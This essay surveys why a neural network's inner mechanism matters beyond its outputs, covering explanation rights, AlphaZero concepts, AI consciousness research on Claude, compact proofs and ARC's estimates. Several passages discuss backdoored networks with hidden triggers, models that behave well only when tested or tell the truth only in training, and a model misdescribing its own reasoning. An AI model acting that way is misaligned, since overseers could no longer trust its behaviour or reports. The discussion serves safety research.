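Suppose a bank's program refuses Maria a mortgage. Even if the refusal is correct by the bank's standards and no explanation will reverse it, she may want to know why. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives mortgage assessment as an example of a field that can't adopt opaque models because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Chalmers uses "explainability" for explanations meant for people like Maria, and "interpretability", in its narrower sense, for more technical explanations meant for researchers.

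In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People can't easily opt out of dealing with banks, employers and courts, which have a lot of power over them. To look after their own interests, they need to know the rules well enough to plan around them and to object to mistakes or unfair treatment. Maria could pay off a credit card before reapplying, or point out that the bank has mixed up her records with someone else's. An explanation can help her do either, even if the program stays the same.

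Maya Krishnan takes the opposite side in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that nobody has said clearly enough what it means for an algorithm to be interpretable, and that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions and freedom from discrimination. There are often other ways to reach those ends. A regulator can measure how often the program is wrong about each group of applicants, or examine its training data.

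Krishnan makes a good argument against the idea that Maria needs to know about the network's internals. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. One program might check whether debt divided by income is more than 0.4, and another whether debt is more than 0.4 times income. Maria doesn't need to know which program the bank runs. She needs to know the rule, which is a fact about inputs and outputs, and the bank's reason for adopting it, which is a fact about the bank.

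Interpretability still has a use under Vredenburgh's argument, because a network with hundreds of inputs may not follow any rule short enough to tell Maria. All its outputs together would contain the answer, but in a form she couldn't use. If studying the internals helps someone find an accurate summary, the research has value for her even if it never changes a decision.

A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union shows how much an institution can explain without examining the network's internals. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It said that a complicated formula would not be enough, but that it might be enough to tell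 the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The answer that the Court suggested describes the program's outputs on other inputs, although the words "actually applied" seem to require an account of the mechanism. A company can produce this answer by changing a few entries and running the program again. Maria's answer might be that the bank would have said yes if she had owed €4,000 less. The answer would be the same for any functionally equivalent program.

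Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a further right to people who suffer a serious adverse decision based on a high-risk system, such as those that employers use for recruitment and banks use for credit scoring. They can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. Article 86 is separate from those duties, so it may formally apply already, but people are unlikely to get much use from it until the duties take effect.

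Some philosophers doubt that people should insist on explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. He thinks careful evidence of accuracy should usually count for more than an explanation, partly because medical theories about mechanisms have so often been wrong.

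This is more convincing for medicine than for lending. A patient and a doctor generally want the same thing, so a patient has little reason to argue with an accurate diagnosis. Maria's interests partly conflict with the bank's. She could accept that the program predicts defaults accurately and still think it unfair to count how often she has moved house, but she can only make that objection if she knows the program counts it.

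John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect a double standard in which people demand more detailed explanations of machine decisions than of human ones. People accept a loan officer's reasons in ordinary terms, such as an applicant's debts, without asking what her neurons did. Zerilli and his colleagues think explanations of machines should aim at about the same level.

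People can give false reasons for their choices. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had turned down. Language models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that a model that had added two numbers said it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Internally, it had used a different method, in which one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

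We can treat humans and machines alike and still check the reasons they give. When someone suspects that an employer has lied about its reasons, lawyers read its emails and cross-examine its managers. Looking at a network's internals is the nearest equivalent for a machine.

The applicant who lives twelve miles from the warehouse might need such an investigation. If she asks why she didn't get the job, the employer can answer that she lives too far away. That answer is true if the employer runs Program F and false if it runs Program E, and no test of outputs could show which. Most of what Vredenburgh wants for people doesn't depend on cases like this. Still, anyone who thinks institutions owe people the true reason, not just one that predicts the same decisions, has to care about mechanism here.

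### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Researchers may want to understand a system because it has learned something that people don't know. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that even grandmasters lacked, then tried to teach grandmasters those ideas.

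AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the activations along a continuation that it preferred, $z_t^{+}$ at step $t$, with those along a worse one that it had also considered, $z_t^{-}$. They searched for a vector $v$, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step. Such a vector might stand for an idea that explains the preference, such as a plan that takes several moves to pay off.

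A vector might also stand for nothing that anyone could learn, so they filtered the candidates. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They tested whether the concept was new by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games captured its vector better than patterns from human games did.

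In the last stage, four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the concepts without help, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzles. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase.

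If the concepts are useful, they are useful to human players, so the research has instrumental value even if the system behaves no better.

The knowledge grandmasters gained from AlphaZero may have been present in its outputs, but its internals made that knowledge much easier to find. The grandmasters studied moves, not activations, and a patient coach with a large collection of AlphaZero's games might have picked out the same positions. Any functionally equivalent program would also play the same chess. But the researchers used the internals to identify which positions belonged together. Without that guidance, they would have had to search an enormous number of games for patterns that, by assumption, no human had a name for.

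That gives a scientist a reason to prefer one functionally equivalent network to another. The picture-drawing networks of Kumar and colleagues produced matching images, but their internals differed greatly in quality. If chess networks can differ in the same way, this method might extract concepts from a well-organised network but none from a tangled one that plays identical moves.

In other cases the mechanism is itself the discovery. Everyone already knows the outputs of a network that adds hours on a clock face. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks have more than one way of computing them, which nobody could have learned from the outputs alone. Amodei describes a less extreme example in biology, where AI systems predict DNA and protein data well but people often can't understand the patterns behind the predictions. A biologist with a perfect predictor could find out what any sequence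 will do and still might not know why.

Understanding how a system works often leads to benefits outside it, such as better predictions or new drugs, and these can arrive without any change in its outputs. Even without those benefits, a mathematician can value knowing about the Pizza algorithm simply because they enjoy it.

### Moral status

A being has moral status if others ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. Many philosophers think that a being has moral status if it is conscious, or at least if some of its experiences feel good or bad. If so, people who use an AI system need to know whether it is conscious, and they probably cannot find out from its outputs.

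In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table, which its makers have filled in advance with sensible replies to everything anyone could type. The machine would talk like an intelligent person, but it would do nothing except find the right row. Nobody could build a table that large, but the example still shows that a system could match a person's outputs and have almost nothing in common with the person internally.

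Several scientific theories of consciousness would distinguish between systems that produce the same outputs in different ways. According to recurrent processing theory, a brain becomes conscious of what it sees only when later stages of processing feed back to earlier ones. But a network with feedback can be functionally equivalent to one without it. For example, one network could run a number three times through a unit that halves it and adds 1, while another passes the number through three copies of that unit in a row, with no loop. Given 6, both compute 4, then 3, then 2.5, and their outputs match for every other number too. Neither of these networks is conscious, but the same can be done with much larger networks, for any fixed number of steps. So if feedback is necessary for consciousness, outputs alone can't show whether a system meets that condition.

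Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, doesn't by itself imply that the right outputs are enough for having a mind. Most functionalists also count a state's effects on other internal states, and Block's table has almost no such states. Only those who consider just inputs and outputs must treat the table and the person alike. Their best argument is that people already judge one another this way. We believe a friend is in pain without examining her brain, and if a machine responded as she does in every situation, it might seem like prejudice to demand more evidence from the machine.

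Chalmers describes a similar disagreement between two philosophers about how to work out what a person believes and wants. Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows only the person's behaviour, while David Lewis imagines one who knows all the physical facts. Only Lewis's interpreter could assign different beliefs to two functionally equivalent systems.

The argument from friendship is weaker for language models than for animals or people. We know that a friend has a brain like ours and did not learn to wince by reading about it. A language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any, because it learned from human writing and would probably produce moving descriptions of pain whether or not it could feel it. Its developers can also train it to claim feelings or to deny them.

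*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is a large study that searched Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, for something similar to the "workspace" in global workspace theory. The researchers work for Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. The theory comes from psychology and neuroscience, and starts from the observation that most of what a brain does is unconscious. Many specialised processes run in parallel, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that they can all read. On this theory, a person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace, and can therefore talk about it and reason with it.

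They looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. At each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one token would affect the model's final state $h_{\text{final}}$ at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

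Multiplying a model's activations by $J_\ell$, and then applying the step that normally turns its final state into token scores, produces a ranked list of words. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, the list picks out words that the activations would tend to make the model say across many contexts, not just in the present one. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives, and they call the states it picks out the J-space.

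In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the variance. Yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the outside part did so only 5% of the time.

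The J-space also seems to hold steps of silent reasoning. When the researchers asked the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the text. Other tasks bypass the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French but could still continue it in Spanish.

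Gurnee and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. They also don't claim to have found everything that global workspace theory describes in the brain. A transformer has no clearly separate specialised processors, and within a single pass no information returns from later layers to earlier ones. They say their results have no bearing on theories that tie consciousness to living tissue or to the physical causal structure of a brain. Someone who holds such a theory would have to examine the chips as well as the computation.

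How much one can conclude about consciousness from the results depends heavily on the theory one starts with. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and their replies appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something is having it in the workspace. They find the parallels striking, but list differences such as Claude's lack of a body and of lasting memories of its conversations. They also expect some critics to argue that Claude has a workspace but obviously feels nothing, so the theory must be false.

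Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible welfare of AI systems, are more cautious in their part of the commentary. They distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to have an experience. They think the study provides strong evidence that some of Claude's internal states are available in this way. They are less sure that those states form a single unified stream, let alone a full workspace. Part of the evidence for a workspace is that J-space vectors influence many parts of the network. But the lens selects vectors for their influence on outputs, so they might have this effect through many unrelated routes.

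Even a real workspace might not be enough for phenomenal consciousness. Scientists developed the theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. Butlin and his co-authors point out that these comparisons can't reveal a requirement that every living person meets, such as having a body to keep alive. They conclude that the study should modestly raise our estimate of how likely language models are to have experiences. They also note that some philosophers think access consciousness or agency could give a system moral status without phenomenal consciousness.

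One experiment in the study found an internal difference that the outputs did not show. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the option it had rejected, and let it continue. Claude argued for that option in 88% of cases and stopped in another 11%. However, immediately after the unwanted choice, the word "BUT" stood out in the J-space much more than after a choice the model agreed with. When the researchers instead gave it a false statement to continue, it corrected itself or stopped nearly every time.

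The researchers describe this as an objection the model does not voice. Butlin and his co-authors call the evidence striking but warn that merely thinking something is bad doesn't feel bad, so it would take further evidence to show that the model minds.

A behaviourist could also point out that the lens finds things a model would tend to say in some context. The "BUT" would then be a fact about the model's outputs on different inputs, much like the auditor's altered forms. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the J-space is entirely separate from behaviour, but it doesn't help with Block's table, which would give the same answers in all those contexts and contain no vector to swap. If global workspace theory is right, a system with a workspace that gave the same answers as the table would be conscious, and the table would not.

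The formula for expected harm counts only the harm that outputs do, so it would assign zero to a system that suffers while giving useful answers. A developer could conceivably produce such a system just by training a model not to mention distress. People could try to extend the out-of-distribution argument to moral status by saying that a suffering system may one day act against its users, but this gives users only a self-interested reason to treat it well, and no reason if it will never complain or resist.

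## What can be proved about behaviour from a network's internals

If a network's mechanism matters because of how the network might behave on untested inputs, people who understand the mechanism should be able to make reliable claims about that behaviour. The most reliable claims would be mathematically proved, and researchers have proved some for very small networks.

### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

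Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each of which takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. The theorem they wanted to prove about each network $f$ has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(x, f(x))\,] \ge b,$$

where $D$ says how likely each input is and $s$ scores the output. In this study every list was equally likely, and a network scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. So $b$ is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

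Each proof has two parts. The first is a proof that a procedure, given the weights of any network of this design, returns a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that procedure on one particular network, which establishes a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The length of the proof is therefore roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

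A procedure that always returns 0 gives a very short proof of a useless bound on accuracy. At the other extreme, the researchers can run the network on every possible list and count the right answers. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ lists, and running them all takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, without requiring any knowledge of how the network works. But each extra number in the list would multiply the work by at least 64.

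To find shorter proofs, the researchers had to work out the mechanism. The attention part of the network gives each number in the list a weight that depends almost entirely on the number's size. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 50, 47, 30, 12, the number 50 gets about 41 times the weight of 47, and about 98% of the total. Another part of the network copies to the output whichever number has the most weight. A third path carries the last number in the list directly to the output but has little effect.

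This structure lets the researchers skip most of the lists. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 12, and the other two are $x$ and $y$. Take any wrong answer, subtract the network's score for the right answer from its score for the wrong one, and multiply by the total attention weight, which is always positive. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the result has the form

$$A + g(x) + g(y),$$

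where $A$ comes from the 50 and the 12. The network avoids the wrong answer if this is negative. Now suppose the researchers have checked the list with two $x$'s and the list with two $y$'s, so they know that $A + 2g(x) < 0$ and $A + 2g(y) < 0$. Adding these and halving gives $A + g(x) + g(y) < 0$. The network must therefore be right about the mixed list too, and they don't have to run it.

The proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, and there are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ ways to choose the three. For each choice, it assumes the least favourable order. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, 4 million times fewer than running the network on every list, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

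Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time. The researchers then have to study parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 0 to a score when the largest number is 20 and 10 when it is 21, while another adds 10 when it is 20 and 0 when it is 21. Together they always add 10, but adding their separate minimums guarantees only 0. If the researchers know that the second part depends mostly on the largest number, they can add its average for each largest number to the first part before taking the minimum. They then assume the worst only about the second part's small deviations from that average. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

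| Method of proof | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without it | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the two-at-a-time method. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the simple account of attention more closely.

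This is good evidence that understanding can replace some testing, at least in a small network. The reduction in testing would be greater with more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 instead of 64, there would be about $6 \times 10^{18}$ lists of four numbers, but only about $10^{14}$ ways to choose three and $2.5 \times 10^9$ ways to choose two.

However, a network guaranteed to be right on 95.3% of the 16.8 million lists could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 of them, and the single list needed to trigger a Trojan could easily be among those. The theorem's general form lets researchers choose a score that heavily penalises disasters, but they would have to define a disaster precisely and make their bound accurate enough to detect one that happens once in a million uses.

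These proofs also give people a reason to prefer one functionally equivalent network to another. If a company runs both networks on every input, it will get the same guarantee for each. If that would take too long, it might get a strong guarantee for a network with a tidy mechanism and none for a tangled one. The tidy mechanism's value is still instrumental, because the company wants it only to predict the network's outputs.

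### Small errors that might add up

A key obstacle to short proofs is the random-looking leftover weights that Gross described to AXRP. In the networks that find the largest number, one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of the attention. But the attention scores come from multiplying several large tables of weights, and multiplying them in full makes the proof longer. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, each simplification left a small error. They had no short way to show that these errors don't reinforce one another, so they had to assume that they do. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

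The worst case is misleading when many random errors are added together. If 10,000 errors each have size 1 and random signs, the size of their total will usually be around 100, but in the worst case it is 10,000. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can rule it out, and observing that the signs look random doesn't rule it out.

These transformers have only one layer, and the problem could be much more serious in large models, where each further layer takes in the errors of the layers before it and may enlarge them. The researchers suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors stay small, at least none that a person could follow. They suggest looking instead for guarantees about what typically happens.

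### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to develop guarantees of that kind. It used to call them heuristic explanations and now usually calls them mechanistic estimates. The idea is to calculate a network's average output from its weights, treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related. Treating the 10,000 errors as unrelated gives a typical total of about 100.

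ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and they are independent of one another. The chance of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Testers would need about $10^{18}$ random inputs to measure this risk by waiting for a catastrophe. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million inputs in total. But if the conditions tend to occur together, the true risk could be as high as one in a million, so the overall estimate is reliable only if that person notices such correlations.

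ARC doesn't allow its estimates to rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes $n$ binary digits, and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. ARC's estimator should now put the average at $100/2^n$, because only those 100 outputs are known and no reason has been found why the others should be similar. Most people would instead conclude that the output is usually 1. ARC's rule makes sense if the model might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

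ARC's central conjecture is that estimates of this kind can always do at least as well as random testing. Testers who average the outputs of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs can expect a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the outputs. According to a simple version of the conjecture, for every network design there is an estimator $G$, and for every choice of weights $\theta$ there is a fairly short explanation $\pi$, such that

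$$\left(G(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[f_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[f_\theta(x)],$$

with no more computing time than the testers need, up to a constant factor. This version has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

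The explanation is for an algorithm to use, and ARC expects that it may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. If the research succeeds, a developer could learn how often a model will do something terrible without anyone learning how the model works. That would satisfy someone who cares only about outputs, but it wouldn't help a scientist who is curious about the mechanism or a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

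So far, the method works best on networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the distribution of inputs changes through each layer. For a single unit that computes $\max(0, x)$, where $x$ follows the standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4$ without running the unit on any sample inputs. A unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its total approximately follows a bell curve too, and the same calculation works again. To be more accurate, they also track how the units vary together and how far their values depart from a bell curve.

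On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of this method had a squared error around 10 to 100 times smaller than random testing with the same amount of computation. The method also estimated the probability of rare events well. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its typical error was under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 tests. That many tests would almost certainly not produce even one such event.

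However, the method did worse on deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed versions performed worse than random testing. Wu and colleagues also have good guarantees only for untrained networks, which developers don't release.

Trained networks are much harder to analyse, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers explained a network with 10 weights almost completely, and calculated from its weights that it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand one with 32 weights.

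ARC's researchers have not managed to explain a network with 432 weights, which gets 95.3% of lists of ten numbers right. They do know what several of its 16 hidden units do. For example, one roughly tracks the largest positive number so far, leaving out the most recent. They used what they had learned to build a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they can't calculate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they can measure it by testing, and ARC says it would consider doing so a major breakthrough. People can therefore explain many of a network's parts and still be unable to predict how often it will fail.

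In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who went back to ARC as its executive director in 2026, describes the work as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

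Christiano's reason for pursuing work with such long odds is close to the out-of-distribution argument. He writes that if people understood why a model's answers are accurate in training, they could predict when the answers will become less accurate, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. ARC also wants to detect answers that look good for the wrong reasons. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet stated this second goal as a precise mathematical conjecture.

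### Several accounts of one network

A proof about a network's outputs is valid however the researchers arrived at it. People who care about the mechanism for its own sake also want to know which account of it is true. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the study that matched two algorithms to one small XOR network, suggests that there may be no single true account.

One of the two algorithms works out "$a$ or $b$" and "not both", then checks whether both are true. The other works out "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$", then checks whether either is true. They always give the same answer, but through different steps. When both bits are 1, the first algorithm's steps give 1 and 0, and the second's give 0 and 0.

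To test an algorithm, the researchers matched each of its steps to some of the network's units and decided which activations would count as 0 and which as 1. They ran the network on one input, replaced those units' activations with the ones from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms' predictions were correct in every test.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, looking first for circuits that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, and then for logical steps that fit each unit's activations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

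A single unit can have more than one interpretation. If a unit computes $\max(0, a+b)$ and its inputs are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and AND if only 2 does. But if the network computes XOR and its only other unit computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, which is also AND, the AND interpretation of the first unit fails, because AND alone isn't enough to compute XOR. More interpretations can remain possible in a network with more units.

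The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers increased the number of units in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one interpretation. These networks are all tiny, and the results may not carry over to language models, but nobody has shown why the problem should disappear in larger networks.

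The huge totals make the disagreement look worse than it is, because the study counts two accounts as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two circuits may each be enough to compute XOR, so both accounts can be true. It is more troubling that two different algorithms passed the same test.

This matters for some of the reasons people give for caring about mechanism when outputs stay the same. The two hiring programs described earlier both reject anyone who is Black or lives too far away, but one checks race first and the other checks distance first. A programmer can read the order of the checks in the code. But if a network learned the same rule, an account in which it checks race first and an account in which it checks distance first might both pass every test. In that case, the network's weights and activations would still be definite,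 but there may be no fact about which ground led it to reject a particular applicant, apart from the standards that researchers choose for a good account.

One reply is that an account of a mechanism only needs to predict what the network will do and show people how to change it, even if it isn't the only correct account. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. An engineer could treat two accounts of a network the same way.

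This is a good reply for people who value interpretability as a means to better behaviour, as long as the accounts also make the same predictions about untested inputs. That is easy to check for XOR, which has only four basic inputs. But two accounts of a language model might fit every test and still make different predictions about a rare trigger, and it would be very important to know which was right. The reply is much less helpful to the job applicant, who can already predict her rejection and wants to know the reason for it.

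Researchers could also set stricter standards, such as requiring an account to cover everything that happens inside the network or to justify whatever it leaves out. In the XOR experiments, choosing the simplest account left more than one candidate. Gross and colleagues suggest judging an account by the strength of the guarantee it makes possible. This ties the quality of an explanation to behaviour, but two different accounts could still support equally strong guarantees.

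### Limits on any method

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property. This holds for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem seems to rule out guarantees about software altogether.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever outputs the word "delete". Given any program, they could write a new one that runs the first program silently and then outputs "delete". The new program outputs "delete" only if the first one finishes. So the checker could be used to tell, for every program, whether it finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

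Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a neural network with a limited input length. Each run finishes in a fixed number of steps, and there are only finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could try them all, as Gross and his colleagues did with their 16.8 million lists. The theorem does apply to an idealised AI agent that runs a model repeatedly with unlimited external memory, because such an agent could carry out any program. Even then, the theorem only rules out a checker that works for every program. Programmers often prove things about particular programs, such as that merge sort always returns a sorted list.

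The main obstacle to proving how a finite network behaves is the amount of computation required. A language model has far too many possible prompts to try each one, and methods that avoid doing so also have limits. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of networks made of units like $\max(0, x)$ is NP-complete. No known method can solve every problem of this type in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

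Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted flaws are provably hard to find even for someone who has all the weights. This result concerns networks deliberately built to resist inspection, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find faults that arise in ordinary training. But it is a serious problem for anyone who downloads a model from a stranger. ARC hopes to avoid such difficulties by tracking a network throughout training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. A developer could do this with its own models, but a customer who receives only the finished weights could not.

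## What the public and researchers say they want from interpretability

Arguments for caring about mechanism often rest on imagined examples, such as the two hiring programs that reject the same people for different reasons. These examples don't show how many people care how an AI system works, or what they would give up to find out. Several teams have asked members of the public such questions, and one has surveyed researchers who work on language technology. Interpretability researchers have also debated what their work is for.

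### Ratings and choices

People usually say that explanations of AI decisions matter. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". "Explainable" meant that people could understand its decisions in non-technical terms. The median rating was 4 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings hardly differed between people who read about an AI that decides and those who read about one that only advises.

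Two samples matched to the American and British populations by age, gender and race averaged 3.70 and 3.68. In a further study, people cared more about explanations when a decision had serious consequences and when it allocated scarce resources, such as vaccines.

The researchers also asked 261 people about AI models that are right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and the average never dropped below 3.72. Nussberger and colleagues conclude that people value interpretability in its own right, and this result gives that conclusion some support. A model that is right 90% of the time makes a quarter as many mistakes as one that is right 60% of the time, so people who wanted explanations only to catch mistakes should have cared much less about explanations from the more accurate model. But survey answers often change little when the numbers in the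 question change, and an AI that gets one decision in ten wrong still makes plenty of mistakes to catch.

Holm and Ploug (2023), in *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, asked 643 Danish adults about settings that ranged from medical diagnosis to parking tickets. People agreed almost equally that it was important for a human to be able to explain the decision and for the system to perform at least as well as a human. On a scale where 1 means "completely agree", the averages were 1.49 to 1.78 for explanation and 1.57 to 1.80 for performance. These ratings don't show which of the two people would give up if they had to choose. In the largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) found that patients preferred explainable AI and wanted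 doctors to lead decisions, but the results don't show which they would give up either. The survey covered 13,806 patients in 43 countries, recruited from whoever was available at 74 hospitals rather than by random sampling.

When Nussberger and colleagues asked people to trade accuracy against explainability, people leaned towards accuracy on average. In two of their studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants used a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They leaned slightly further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. The same conditions also made people rate explanations as more important, perhaps because someone facing a serious decision wants more of both. The slider probably exaggerates the preference for accuracy, since hardly anyone would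 want an AI that is never right. The average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so people's answers varied widely.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much more time to think. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people met for five days each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The jurors heard from expert witnesses and then chose between three systems in four scenarios. One system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another matched an expert and could say which factors mattered but not how. The last was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

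| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Judging whether an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

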